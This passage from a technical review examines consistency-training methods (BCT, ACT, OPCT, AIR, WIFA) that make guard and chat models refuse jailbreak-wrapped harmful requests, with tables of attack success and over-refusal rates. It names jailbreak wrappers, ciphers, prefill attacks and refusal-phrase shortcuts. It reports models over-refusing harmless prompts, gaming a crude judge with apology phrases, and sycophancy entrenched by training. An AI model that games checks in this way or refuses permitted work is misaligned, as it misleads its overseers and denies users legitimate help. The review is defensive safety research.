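- **Calibration loss:** penalises a mismatch between the guard's confidence in one view and the average probability it gives the correct label on the case's other views. Overconfidence costs more than underconfidence.

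Suppose a case is harmful and the guard is 90% confident that every view of it is safe. Pinneri and Louizos's loss would be zero because the scores agree. *UniGuard* penalises agreement on the wrong verdict. The correct label has a probability of only 0.1 on the other views, so the guard's confidence is 0.8 too high. The classification loss is also large, at −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 per view.

On three tests with unfamiliar formats or safety policies, the trained guard's F1 was on average 45 points higher than the starting guard's. On ordinary prompts and responses, its F1 fell by 0.35 points. Much of the gain may come from seeing labelled examples in new formats, since the starting guard had been trained on prompts and responses. The views also differ more in structure than in wording, so the result does not show that prompt paraphrases would help.

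Guard models may need little extra training to treat reworded prompts alike. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English and left everything else unchanged. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing. TS-Guard, a guard built for this task, changed 4.5% of its verdicts under the placebo and between 4.6% and 6.4% under the rewordings. For most guards, rewording added at most 1.4 percentage points to the placebo rate, and the largest increase was 3.5 points.

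These figures are not comparable with the label flip rates in the earlier tables, because the guards were judging an action, with the request only as context, and each rate covers one rewording. The figures still show why a placebo is useful. Pinneri and Louizos attribute every flip to a change of wording, although some guards may change their verdict on borderline responses after almost any edit.

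A guard can also give consistent verdicts without needing to understand the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, never changed its verdict when they reworded the request. It also gave the same 3,660 verdicts when they removed the request entirely, apparently because it could judge from the record of the agent's actions alone.

Consistency across styles also doesn't guarantee accuracy on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point across seven prompt styles, but was 91% on prompts from public test sets and 34% on 145 newly written ones. The guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts, or the new ones may have been harder.

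### Refusal phrases as a shortcut

Paraphrase training does not fix another weakness. Feng and colleagues found that adding refusal wording to a harmful response, while keeping all the harmful content, can make a guard label it harmless. The training data is probably the cause. In WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guards, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these are labelled harmless. In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard can do well on such data by treating refusal wording as proof that a response is harmless.

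Feng and colleagues tested nine guards. In WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusal phrases flipped the verdict on 37.7% of the harmful responses in one test. Three neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%, so the effect comes from the refusal, not from added text in general. Two guards trained on data with a wider range of safe responses, such as explanations of risks and offers of other help, were barely more sensitive to refusals than to neutral sentences. This fits the training-data explanation, although the guards also differ in other ways. *Style Over Substance* (2026) contains evidence of a similar shift in Llama Guard 4.

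A paraphrase penalty would not correct this error, because every faithful paraphrase of such a response still contains both the refusal and the harm. It might even spread the shortcut. After consistency training, Llama Guard 3 8B's score for "Let's move on to another topic." rose from 0.72 to 0.93. The higher score is correct for a plain refusal, but the guard could also have learned to treat more phrases as signs of safety. Comparing its scores before and after training on harmful responses with unusual refusals added would show whether it had.

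Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without consistency training by switching off a small set of components inside each guard that contributed to the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average rate at which refusal phrases flipped the verdict fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 for detecting harmful responses fell only from 75.3% to 75.0%. The guards also recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before. A consistency method could target the same error by pairing each harmful response with a copy that includes a refusal, provided that a label sets the verdict for both to "unsafe".

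## Training a model to answer a wrapped request as it answers the plain one

Training a guard model on paraphrases requires a rule for choosing the score they should share. When a chat model refuses a plain request but complies with a wrapped version, its own refusal can serve as the target. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested two ways of training models to treat the wrapped request like the plain one. Copying the response greatly reduced attack success rates in five models, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Copying internal states had a smaller effect on both. Later experiments have had conflicting results on how well copying the response works, and none of them cleanly separates new requests from new wrappers.

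### Copying the response

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is supervised fine-tuning in which the prompt and the target response come from different versions of a request. Chua and colleagues introduced it to make models less swayed by opinions that users put in their questions. Irpan and colleagues apply it to jailbreaks in four steps:

1. Take a harmful request, such as one for help with forging a passport, and put it inside a wrapper, such as a role-play.
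2. Record the model's responses to the plain and the wrapped request.
3. Keep the pair only if the model refuses the plain request and answers the wrapped one.
4. Fine-tune the model, in one pass through the data, to give its plain-request response to the wrapped request.

If y is the recorded response to the plain request, training minimises

L_BCT = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | wrapped request, y_1 … y_(t−1))

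where y_t is the response's t-th token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the refusal begins with "I" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.02 after the wrapped request. The token adds −log 0.02 ≈ 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, it adds only about 0.1.

The training loss, L_BCT, is the consistency term of the general objective with one side held fixed, and there is no separate L_refusal term. Averaged over possible responses, L_BCT equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's responses to the plain request and the trained model's responses to the wrapped one, plus a constant.

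Using the model's own responses as targets also means developers don't have to maintain a fixed set of target refusals. Such a set can go out of date when the developer's policy changes, and it can make a new model worse if the responses came from an older, weaker one.

### Copying the internal state

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares what happens inside the network before the response begins. A language model keeps a vector for each token of the prompt, and every layer adds something to it. These running vectors are the residual stream, and their values after a given layer are its activations. ACT minimises

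L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_θ(wrapped, t, l) − sg[h_θ₀(plain, t, l)]‖²

where h(·, t, l) is the activation at token t after layer l, θ₀ is the original set of weights, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. The stop-gradient, sg, tells the training algorithm to treat the plain request's activation as a constant. All the movement therefore happens on the wrapped side, so the loss doesn't pull the plain request towards the wrapped one.

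Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations would change behaviour, using sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question containing a wrong suggestion, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing activations in only one layer achieved 65%, so ACT covers all layers.

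Irpan and colleagues applied the loss only to the longest suffix of tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position led to what they call "divergent behavior" in early experiments. If the wrapper is a role-play placed before the request, this suffix is the request itself. Training on every position probably failed because the wrapper's own tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so the loss compared activations for unrelated words. Using only the suffix avoids this problem and still captures the wrapper's influence, because each token's activations can depend on everything before it.

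The restriction is a drawback when the wrapper adds text after the request, because the shared suffix may then shrink to the single token that marks the end of the prompt. ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks, though less effectively.

### Results on jailbreaks

The training requests came from HarmBench. The wrappers included role-plays, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. After filtering, each model had between 830 and 1,330 pairs.

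Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from Google, and compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. The first, DPO, used the response to the plain request as the preferred response and the response to the wrapped request as the rejected one. They ran the second, supervised fine-tuning on refusals from the previous generation of models, only on the three newer models.

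The first figure in each cell is the average attack success rate on two sets of wrapped harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest. The second is the average share of harmless look-alike requests from XSTest and the harmless part of WildJailbreak that the model answered.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% / 82.5% | 9.5% / 79.8% | 19.4% / 81.6% | 11.8% / 76.3% | not run |
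| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% / 83.9% | 10.5% / 81.3% | 19.1% / 85.4% | 7.6% / 80.9% | not run |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% / 93.8% | 27.0% / 89.2% | 57.8% / 94.8% | 22.2% / 88.7% | 11.3% / 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% / 95.1% | 14.7% / 91.2% | 47.5% / 97.1% | 9.9% / 81.1% | 11.8% / 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% / 93.8% | 5.7% / 75.5% | 38.1% / 88.3% | 5.8% / 73.8% | 12.6% / 85.1% |

BCT worked well on Gemma 3 27B, where the attack success rate fell by 51 percentage points and the answer rate by only 4. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered from 98.1% to 73.1%. Those prompts resemble jailbreaks in style, so the model may have partly learned to refuse that style.

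The training data would encourage over-refusal, since every target was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alike prompts with helpful answers would fix this, but they did not test it. They also note that some other BCT settings for Gemini caused fewer over-refusals but improved safety less.

ACT had little effect on answer rates in the Gemma models. It was fairly effective against jailbreaks in the Gemma 2 models but much less so in the newer ones. Irpan and colleagues suggest that it trains models to detect harm conservatively, so they miss many jailbreaks but rarely mistake a harmless prompt for one. Combining ACT with BCT on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because ACT's loss had a very small weight.

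DPO and training on the older refusals also taught the models to refuse wrapped requests, and both reduced attack success rates by similar amounts, which weakens the evidence for consistency training in particular. Irpan and colleagues describe their DPO baseline as a variant of BCT. The main benefit may come from including wrapped harmful requests in refusal training, regardless of where the refusals came from.

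Fresh responses helped general ability slightly. After jailbreak training, the three newer models scored 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points higher on MMLU with BCT than with older responses. BCT led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts in the two Gemma 3 models but more in Gemini. The harmless sets contain only 191 prompts in total, so small differences between methods could be chance. The judge is another source of error. It agreed with the researchers on 79% of a sample of harmless cases, though they had deliberately chosen difficult ones.

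BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Gemma 3 27B, for example, avoided a wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions before this training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

BCT and ACT seem to change the network differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT moved the activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart. ACT brought them closer together but barely changed the BCT loss. A model can therefore respond consistently to two prompts without representing them more similarly.

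### Correcting the model's current responses

BCT always trains on responses recorded before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages memorisation of the training wrappers. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model instead responds to the wrapped request at every step, using its current weights. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to produce each token of that response. Training reduces the average of

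δ_t = log p_θ(y_t | wrapped, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − log p_θ₀(y_t | plain, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Suppose the current model starts its response with "Sure", which it gives a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives 0.01. Then δ = log 80 ≈ 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the response instead starts with "I", which the current model gives a probability of 0.1 and the frozen copy gives 0.9, then δ ≈ −2.2 and training makes "I" more likely.

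OPCT reverses the divergence used in BCT. BCT penalises the model for giving a low probability to the recorded refusal, whereas OPCT penalises it for writing responses that would be unlikely given the plain request. OPCT needs more computation because the model must write new responses throughout training.

Han and colleagues trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on another 100. They tried two kinds of attack. The fixed attacks were role-plays and invented scenarios written in advance. For the adaptive attacks, they trained a separate model to find prompts that got past each defended model, and counted a request as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded.

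The table also shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). Each cell gives the percentages for the untrained model, BCT and OPCT, in that order.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0 | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
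| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 / 4.1 / 0.0 | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2 / 0.0 / 1.1 | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

Han and colleagues report BCT's results against adaptive attacks inconsistently. Their abstract implies an average attack success rate of 13%, but their main text gives 5%. The figures in the table come from their detailed results and average 9.6%.

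On both Qwen models, OPCT resisted adaptive attacks better than BCT. BCT's zero on GPT-OSS-20B overstates how well it worked, because the model had largely stopped giving usable answers to anything. Its score on GPQA-Diamond fell to 3.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

That collapse may be due more to the training settings than to BCT itself. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for BCT than for OPCT and made between five and nine passes through the BCT data, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one. OPCT also did more damage than the paper's title suggests, with Qwen3-8B losing 19 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500. Han and colleagues don't report how often these jailbreak-trained models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the near-perfect defence could come with a good deal of over-refusal.

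### Other parts of the network

ACT matches the residual stream, but the components that write to it could be matched instead. Attention heads bring information to each token from earlier ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced a method for each:

- **MLP consistency training (MLPCT)** penalises differences in direction between the MLPs' internal vectors for the plain and wrapped requests.
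- **Attention consistency training (AttCT)** penalises differences in how each head divides its attention among earlier tokens.

Both apply to the tokens the two prompts share and use the original model's state on the plain request as a fixed target. Gautam and colleagues trained five models on filtered WildJailbreak requests and tested each on 100 prompts from each of three sets. The table gives the average attack success rates.

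| Model | Untrained | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 44% | 41% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 40% | 40% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 23% | 26% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 6% | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 26% | 29% | 24% |

AttCT roughly halved the rate in the Gemma models but raised it sixfold in Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training. Only 65 of 400 requests passed the filter for that model, compared with 137 to 175 for the others. The small training set may have contributed to the increase, though Gautam and colleagues do not explain it. Their summary table includes jailbreak results for ACT, but according to their appendix they did not run that test, so those figures are unusable.

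BCT failed here, but Irpan and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of attacks on Gemma 3 4B from 70% to 27%. The two experiments used different training data, wrappers and tests, but Gautam and colleagues may also have trained the model too little. They trained only a small LoRA correction on far fewer requests, and in separate runs BCT hardly changed Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy either, although Irpan and colleagues did change it with BCT. Together, the experiments suggest that BCT's effect depends heavily on how it is run.

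BCT had a clear advantage against prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's response. The prompt's activations can't depend on text that comes after it, so they are the same with and without the attack, and ACT and AttCT have no difference to correct. A version of BCT that compares the model's next-word probabilities removed the increase in compliance caused by prefills, which was 52 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Gemma 3 27B. Part of that improvement may come from the ordinary refusal examples that Gautam and colleagues added to the training.

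### Whether attention to the wrapper causes compliance

AttCT rests on a plausible account of how jailbreaks work, in which the wrapper draws the model's attention away from the harmful request and the model complies because it partly misses the harm. Gautam and colleagues tested this account in three experiments.

In the first experiment, they put 200 harmful requests into four jailbreak wrappers and two harmless ones, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused without a wrapper. The jailbreak wrappers drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so the amount of attention on the wrapper does not predict compliance.

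In the second experiment, Gautam and colleagues removed differences between prompts by sampling 100 responses to a single wrapped request from each of three models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether a response would end in compliance or refusal. They recorded the activations after the response had begun, which makes the result less impressive, because a response may already have started with an apology by its third or fifth token.

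In the third experiment, Gautam and colleagues identified the attention heads whose output changed most under the wrapper, tested the effect of removing them, and switched off the most influential ones. Compliance with new jailbreak prompts fell substantially, while responses to harmless prompts stayed close to normal. Reducing the heads' output or shifting their attention, without switching them off, had weak and inconsistent effects.

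Some attention heads therefore help to cause compliance, but distraction alone is probably not the explanation, at least for the models tested. The information those heads pass on may matter more than how much attention the wrapper receives. This also makes AttCT's success in the Gemma models harder to explain, since the first experiment did not include those models.

### New requests and new wrappers

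A defence that generalises should work even when neither the request nor the wrapper appeared in training. Some experiments come closer to testing this than others.

| Test | Requests | Wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | From other datasets | A mixture of seen and unseen jailbreaks |
| Han and colleagues, fixed attacks | New, from the same dataset | New texts of the same role-play and scenario type |
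| Han and colleagues, adaptive attacks | New, from the same dataset | Written against each defended model, starting from examples of the same type |
| Gautam and colleagues | New, partly from other datasets | Not specified |

Irpan and colleagues do not report results for seen and unseen jailbreaks separately, so it is unclear how much BCT helps with unseen ones. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average attack success rate of 5.7%. If half the test prompts used unseen jailbreaks, the rate on those could be at most 11.4%, far below the 57.5% without BCT. If only a tenth did, the rate could be as high as 57%, which is almost no improvement.

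The fixed attacks in Han and colleagues' experiment are a good test of whether training generalises to new requests, but they barely test whether it generalises to new wrappers. The adaptive attacks are a harder test because the attacker could move away from the training wrappers when they stopped working. OPCT's advantage over BCT appears mainly against these adaptive attacks, which supports the claim that BCT learns the training wrappers too narrowly. However, the attacker started from role-plays and scenarios, so the result may not extend to ciphers or prompts split over several turns.

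One result suggests that the training can transfer to a very different wrapper. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT on jailbreaks cut a measure of sycophancy in Gemma 3 27B by 58%, although the training data contained no user opinions. But the same training did not make the model safer on ClearHarm, and they tested only one model, so it is unclear what the model learned.

A better design would train on some types of wrapper and hold out others, then test both groups of wrappers on requests seen in training and on new ones. The four attack success rates would show whether new requests or new wrappers limit generalisation.

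### When the plain answer is the wrong target

All these methods assume that the model handles the plain request correctly. If it complies with a plain request for help with forging a passport, BCT uses that response as the target and trains the model to give the same help when the request is wrapped. If the wrapper had happened to trigger a refusal, training would remove that refusal. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only requests that the model refused in plain form.

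BCT is not fully self-supervised, because a person or classifier has to decide which plain responses are acceptable for the filter to keep. The filter also can't correct the responses it removes. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to refuse more than a quarter of the harmful requests in their original wording. A model perfectly consistent with those responses would also fail to refuse the same requests in every wrapper. Training might still spread refusals to some of them, as it did with the 47 jailbreaks, but the consistency loss isn't designed to do this. Han and colleagues report the same limitation for OPCT.

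*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives direct evidence that consistency training can strengthen a fault. Its experiments used models deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Consistency training suppressed some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but amplified sycophancy. The paper's explanation is that the training preserves whatever behaviour is stable across the prompts it compares. It recommends correcting stable faults before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards. Faults that develop without deliberate training may respond differently.

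Gautam and colleagues' appendix shows that using BCT to train a model to respond calmly to repeated rejection made it safer, raising its refusal rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. Their main text reports the same two numbers as attack success rates, and so wrongly describes the training as harmful. According to the appendix, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT did cause harm, reducing refusals from 49% to between 34% and 39%.

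A refusal that is correct for the plain request can be wrong for the wrapped one. Wrappers are supposed to leave the request unchanged, but many of the prompts in Han and colleagues' experiment rewrite it. One pairs a request for a phishing script with a request for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim. The refusal should carry over if the scene would contain a usable script, but a scene can also show the deception without giving anyone a working template, and a model trained on this pair would learn to refuse that too. To teach the difference, the training set would also need harmless requests in similar wrappers, with helpful answers as targets.

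## Choosing which response a group of prompts should share

BCT works only if the model already responds correctly to the plain request. Two methods from 2026 choose the shared response differently. Anchor invariance regularisation (AIR) includes a version of each request that a program can grade, and uses the model's score on that version as the standard for the others. Wrapper-based intent-form augmentation (WIFA) puts harmful and harmless requests into the same wrappers and trains the model to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones.

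Models trained with either method refused disguised harmful requests much more often. But AIR's developers did not test for over-refusal, and WIFA's effect on over-refusal varied by model and test. It is also unclear which part of WIFA produced its gains.

### Closing a gap from the wrong side

Suppose a model correctly handles 90% of harmful requests posed as multiple-choice questions but only 50% of those posed inside a role-play. A symmetric penalty on the gap is (a − b)², with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Its slope is 0.8 for a and −0.8 for b, so a training step of size 0.1 moves the two rates to 82% and 58%. Further steps bring them together at 70%. If the role-play rate is ten times harder to change, they meet at about 54%, and nearly all the change comes from the multiple-choice rate getting worse.

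Training also rewards accuracy, which pushes back. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, analyse an objective that includes both forces:

L = ½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

R_a is the risk on the multiple-choice version, which is easy to mark, and R_o is the risk on the open-ended version. Risk here is the error rate, with R_a = 0.1 and R_o = 0.5. With λ = 5, the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If R_a rises to 0.3 and R_o stays at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, even though the model has become worse at one task and no better at the other. This can happen whenever λ is greater than 1/(R_o − R_a), which is 2.5 in this example.

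### Holding the better version still

AIR calls the version that a program can mark the anchor, and replaces the symmetric penalty with

Ω = Σ (R_c − sg[R_anchor])²

where the sum runs over the open-ended versions c, and sg is the stop-gradient that ACT also uses. The penalty now has no slope with respect to the anchor. In the example, the first step moves the role-play rate from 50% to 58%, the second moves it to about 64%, and it keeps rising towards 90%. The penalty itself never pushes the multiple-choice rate down. That rate can still change, because both versions depend on the same weights, as Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

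In the general objective, f(x) would be the average reward for the model's responses to x. AIR therefore makes the model do equally well on each version without making it write the same thing. The model can pick option B for one version and explain a refusal for the other.

AIR also pulls down an open-ended version that scores higher than its anchor. Wang, Yao and colleagues regard this as protection against training that exploits the mistakes of the language model scoring the open-ended responses. To test this, they replaced that judge with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". Without AIR, the model learned to produce the phrases but did not become safe according to a stricter judge. With AIR, it became largely safe by the same measure. However, AIR also pulls down the score of a model that is truly better at role-plays than at multiple-choice questions. For example,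 it would lower a role-play rate of 95% to match a multiple-choice rate of 90%.

AIR works as an addition to group-based reinforcement learning, mainly group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples several responses, three in this experiment, and gives response i the score

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/(σ + ε)

where r_i is its reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely. Since GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, it has no way to notice that the model does better on another version of the same request. AIR reuses the sampled responses to measure that gap, and adds this loss for the open-ended versions:

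L_AIR = −(λ/N) Σ (r̄_anchor − r̄_open) · r_i · log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

A safe response earns 1.25, a safe and constructive one 2.5, and an unsafe one −1. Correct formatting adds 1.25. Suppose the anchors average 3 and a role-play averages 1, a gap of 2. A well-formatted, constructive refusal then has a weight of 2 × 3.75 = 7.5, and a well-formatted unsafe response has a weight of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so training favours the refusal. If the role-play has the higher average, the weights become negative and training favours the unsafe response.

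### Results for safety, morals and mathematics

Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of harmful requests from AdvBench, moral dilemmas and school mathematics problems. The open-ended safety prompts used common jailbreak templates. They used the same groups of prompts to train with every method. The "familiar" tests use prompts constructed in the same way as the training prompts, and the "new" tests use prompts generated by a different model and procedure.

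The first figure in each cell is the share of prompts that the model handled correctly. The second is the share of groups in which it handled every version correctly.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with symmetric penalty | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 96.9% / 71.2% | 82.2% / 35.4% | 98.5% / 84.6% |
| Safety, new | 73.0% / 13.7% | 62.3% / 8.8% | 88.2% / 60.8% |
| Morals, familiar | 75.4% / 34.3% | 58.2% / 7.2% | 85.5% / 59.9% |
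| Morals, new | 62.7% / 14.7% | 53.1% / 3.7% | 80.7% / 47.8% |
| Mathematics, familiar | 93.8% / 64.6% | 93.0% / 60.7% | 93.6% / 63.7% |
| Mathematics, new | 82.3% / 40.7% | 83.2% / 42.5% | 88.5% / 61.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 33.49% is an average of the percentage-point gains in the three subjects. On new groups, AIR gained 47 points for safety, 33 for morals and 20 for mathematics. With a different optimiser, GSPO, the safety gain was again 47 points, but mathematics fell from 54.9% to 51.3%. Programs can mark the answers to most of the mathematics prompts, so AIR has less to correct there.

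The group scores exaggerate how badly GRPO alone did. They are consistent with 102 new safety groups of four prompts each. If so, GRPO failed on 110 prompts in 88 groups, so most of the failed groups contained a single mistake. AIR reduced the failures to 48 prompts in 40 groups, which is still a large improvement.

The evidence that the symmetric penalty damages the anchor is less convincing. The published scores combine anchors with open-ended versions, so we can't tell from them which got worse. The penalty's scores on familiar prompts are also odd. Every other model's familiar safety score corresponds to a whole number of groups out of 104, but the penalty's 35.4% would be 36.8 groups. On new safety prompts, where the figures are consistent, the penalty reduced accuracy by 11 points.

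All the safety prompts came from harmful requests. The mathematics scores show that the model still answers ordinary questions, but none of the results in the table test whether it has begun to refuse harmless questions about weapons or drugs.

### Harmless requests in the same wrappers

In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) address the risk that a model trained only on wrapped harmful requests will learn to refuse the wrapper. They wrote seven families of wrapper: academic research, fiction, safety consulting, a hypothetical case, a role without rules, an amoral persona, and a ban on apologies or refusal phrases. They applied all seven to 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. For example, "How can we reduce air pollution?" appears in the same thriller-writing frame as a request for a fake news article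 meant to cause panic.

The target response restates the original request between two markers, then repeats the response the model gave to that request before training. Wu and colleagues call the restatement an intent analysis, but it contains only the request. The restatement plays roughly the same role as the rewriter in Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail, except that the model does the rewriting itself.

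With two unwrapped versions of each harmful request, the dataset has 5,750 examples: 1,750 wrapped harmful, 3,500 wrapped harmless and 500 unwrapped harmful. As a side effect of the design, the target response ignores everything in the wrapper, including instructions the user may want followed. A novelist who asks for dialogue about air pollution would get the plain answer instead of dialogue.

The clearest example of why training needs harmless prompts in wrappers comes from *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). Bosco and Srinivasan trained a classifier to detect harm, and it flagged 78% of wrapped harmless prompts as harmful. After they added such prompts to its training data, it flagged none.

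Wu and colleagues built two further methods on this data. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training on the harmful examples and the 500 harmless instructions without wrappers. A-GCRT instead adds a penalty for inconsistent decisions within a group. After the model has restated the request, A-GCRT compares the first words of its possible responses:

s(x) = (highest score for a word that starts a refusal) − (highest score for a word that starts an answer)

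A positive s means that the model leans towards refusing. For three wrapped versions of one request, with mean s̄, training minimises

L = L_SFT + 0.3 × [variance of s + max(0, 5 − s̄)]

if the request is harmful. If it is harmless, 5 + s̄ replaces 5 − s̄. Suppose the three versions of a harmful request have scores of 6, 4 and −1. Their mean is 3 and their variance about 8.7, so the bracket comes to 10.7. If all three scores were −4, the model would comply consistently and the variance would be zero, but the bracket would still be 9.

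### Refusals and over-refusals

The main tests of disguised requests use five rewritten versions of SORRY-Bench: a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet), logical appeals, misrepresentation, slang and technical terms. The cipher results are unreliable because they depend heavily on which model judges the responses. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the encoded requests was 10.2% with Qwen2.5-72B, the main judge, and 97.7% with GPT-4o. The table therefore also gives the average without the cipher. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319 harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them, and the XSTest column covers only safe prompts. All figures are refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

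| Training | Five rewritings | Without cipher | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 36.0% | 42.3% | 78.9% | 14.4% |
| RATIONAL | 59.0% | 58.9% | 87.9% | 24.0% |
| WIFA, one stage | 63.6% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 20.0% |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 20.9% |
| A-GCRT | 46.7% | 34.0% | 17.4% | 16.3% |

Without the cipher, RATIONAL, which trains a model to reason about safety before it responds, did slightly better than WIFA-Boost, but it refused far more harmless prompts. A-GCRT refused fewer OR-Bench prompts than the untrained model, and GPT-4o's judgments confirmed this. But without the cipher, A-GCRT refused fewer rewritten harmful requests than the model with ordinary refusal training. It also refused slightly fewer SORRY-Bench requests in their original wording than the untrained model (63.4% against 66.4%).

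A-GCRT looks better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it refused 44.3% of the rewritten harmful requests other than the cipher, about the same as ordinary refusal training (43.6%). It refused 38.9% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 75.4% for ordinary refusal training and 30.9% for the untrained model.

Wu and colleagues ran A-GCRT in six settings, using three models and two sources of harmful requests. Over-refusal fell only on OR-Bench in both Qwen settings, and only on XSTest in both Llama settings and one Mistral setting. WIFA-Boost increased over-refusal on OR-Bench in all six settings.

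Neither test puts harmless requests inside wrappers. The experiment therefore leaves out the case that the wrapped harmless examples were meant to fix.

### Unseen wrappers

The tests also included 15 kinds of attack outside the seven wrapper families. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and to 12.4% with A-GCRT. Five of the 15 are role-plays much like two of the training wrappers, but Qwen's rate also fell on the other ten, from 39.9% to 7.0% with WIFA-Boost and to 17.9% with A-GCRT.

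The improvement was uneven. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt, succeeded 55.5% of the time against the original Qwen model, 1.0% with WIFA-Boost and 26.5% with A-GCRT. On Mistral, one role-play attack still succeeded 74.0% of the time with A-GCRT, down from 89.5%. Attacks tuned separately against each model, which search for a string of characters to add to the prompt, also became less effective. The average success rate of one such attack, GCG, fell from 47.1% to 8.9% with WIFA-Boost and 21.8% with A-GCRT.

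These results are strong evidence that refusals can spread to new wrappers, but much weaker evidence for WIFA's particular design, because Wu and colleagues ran these attacks only on untrained models and models trained with their two final methods. Ordinary training on the wrapped harmful requests might have achieved much of the same reduction, though with more over-refusal.

### Harmless examples, restated requests or grouping

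Wu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen with some parts of WIFA left out. All the versions include the 2,250 harmful examples.

| Harmless examples | Restated request | Total examples | Five rewritings | Without cipher | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2,250 | 38.7% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Plain | No | 4,250 | 40.8% | 47.7% | 72.7% |
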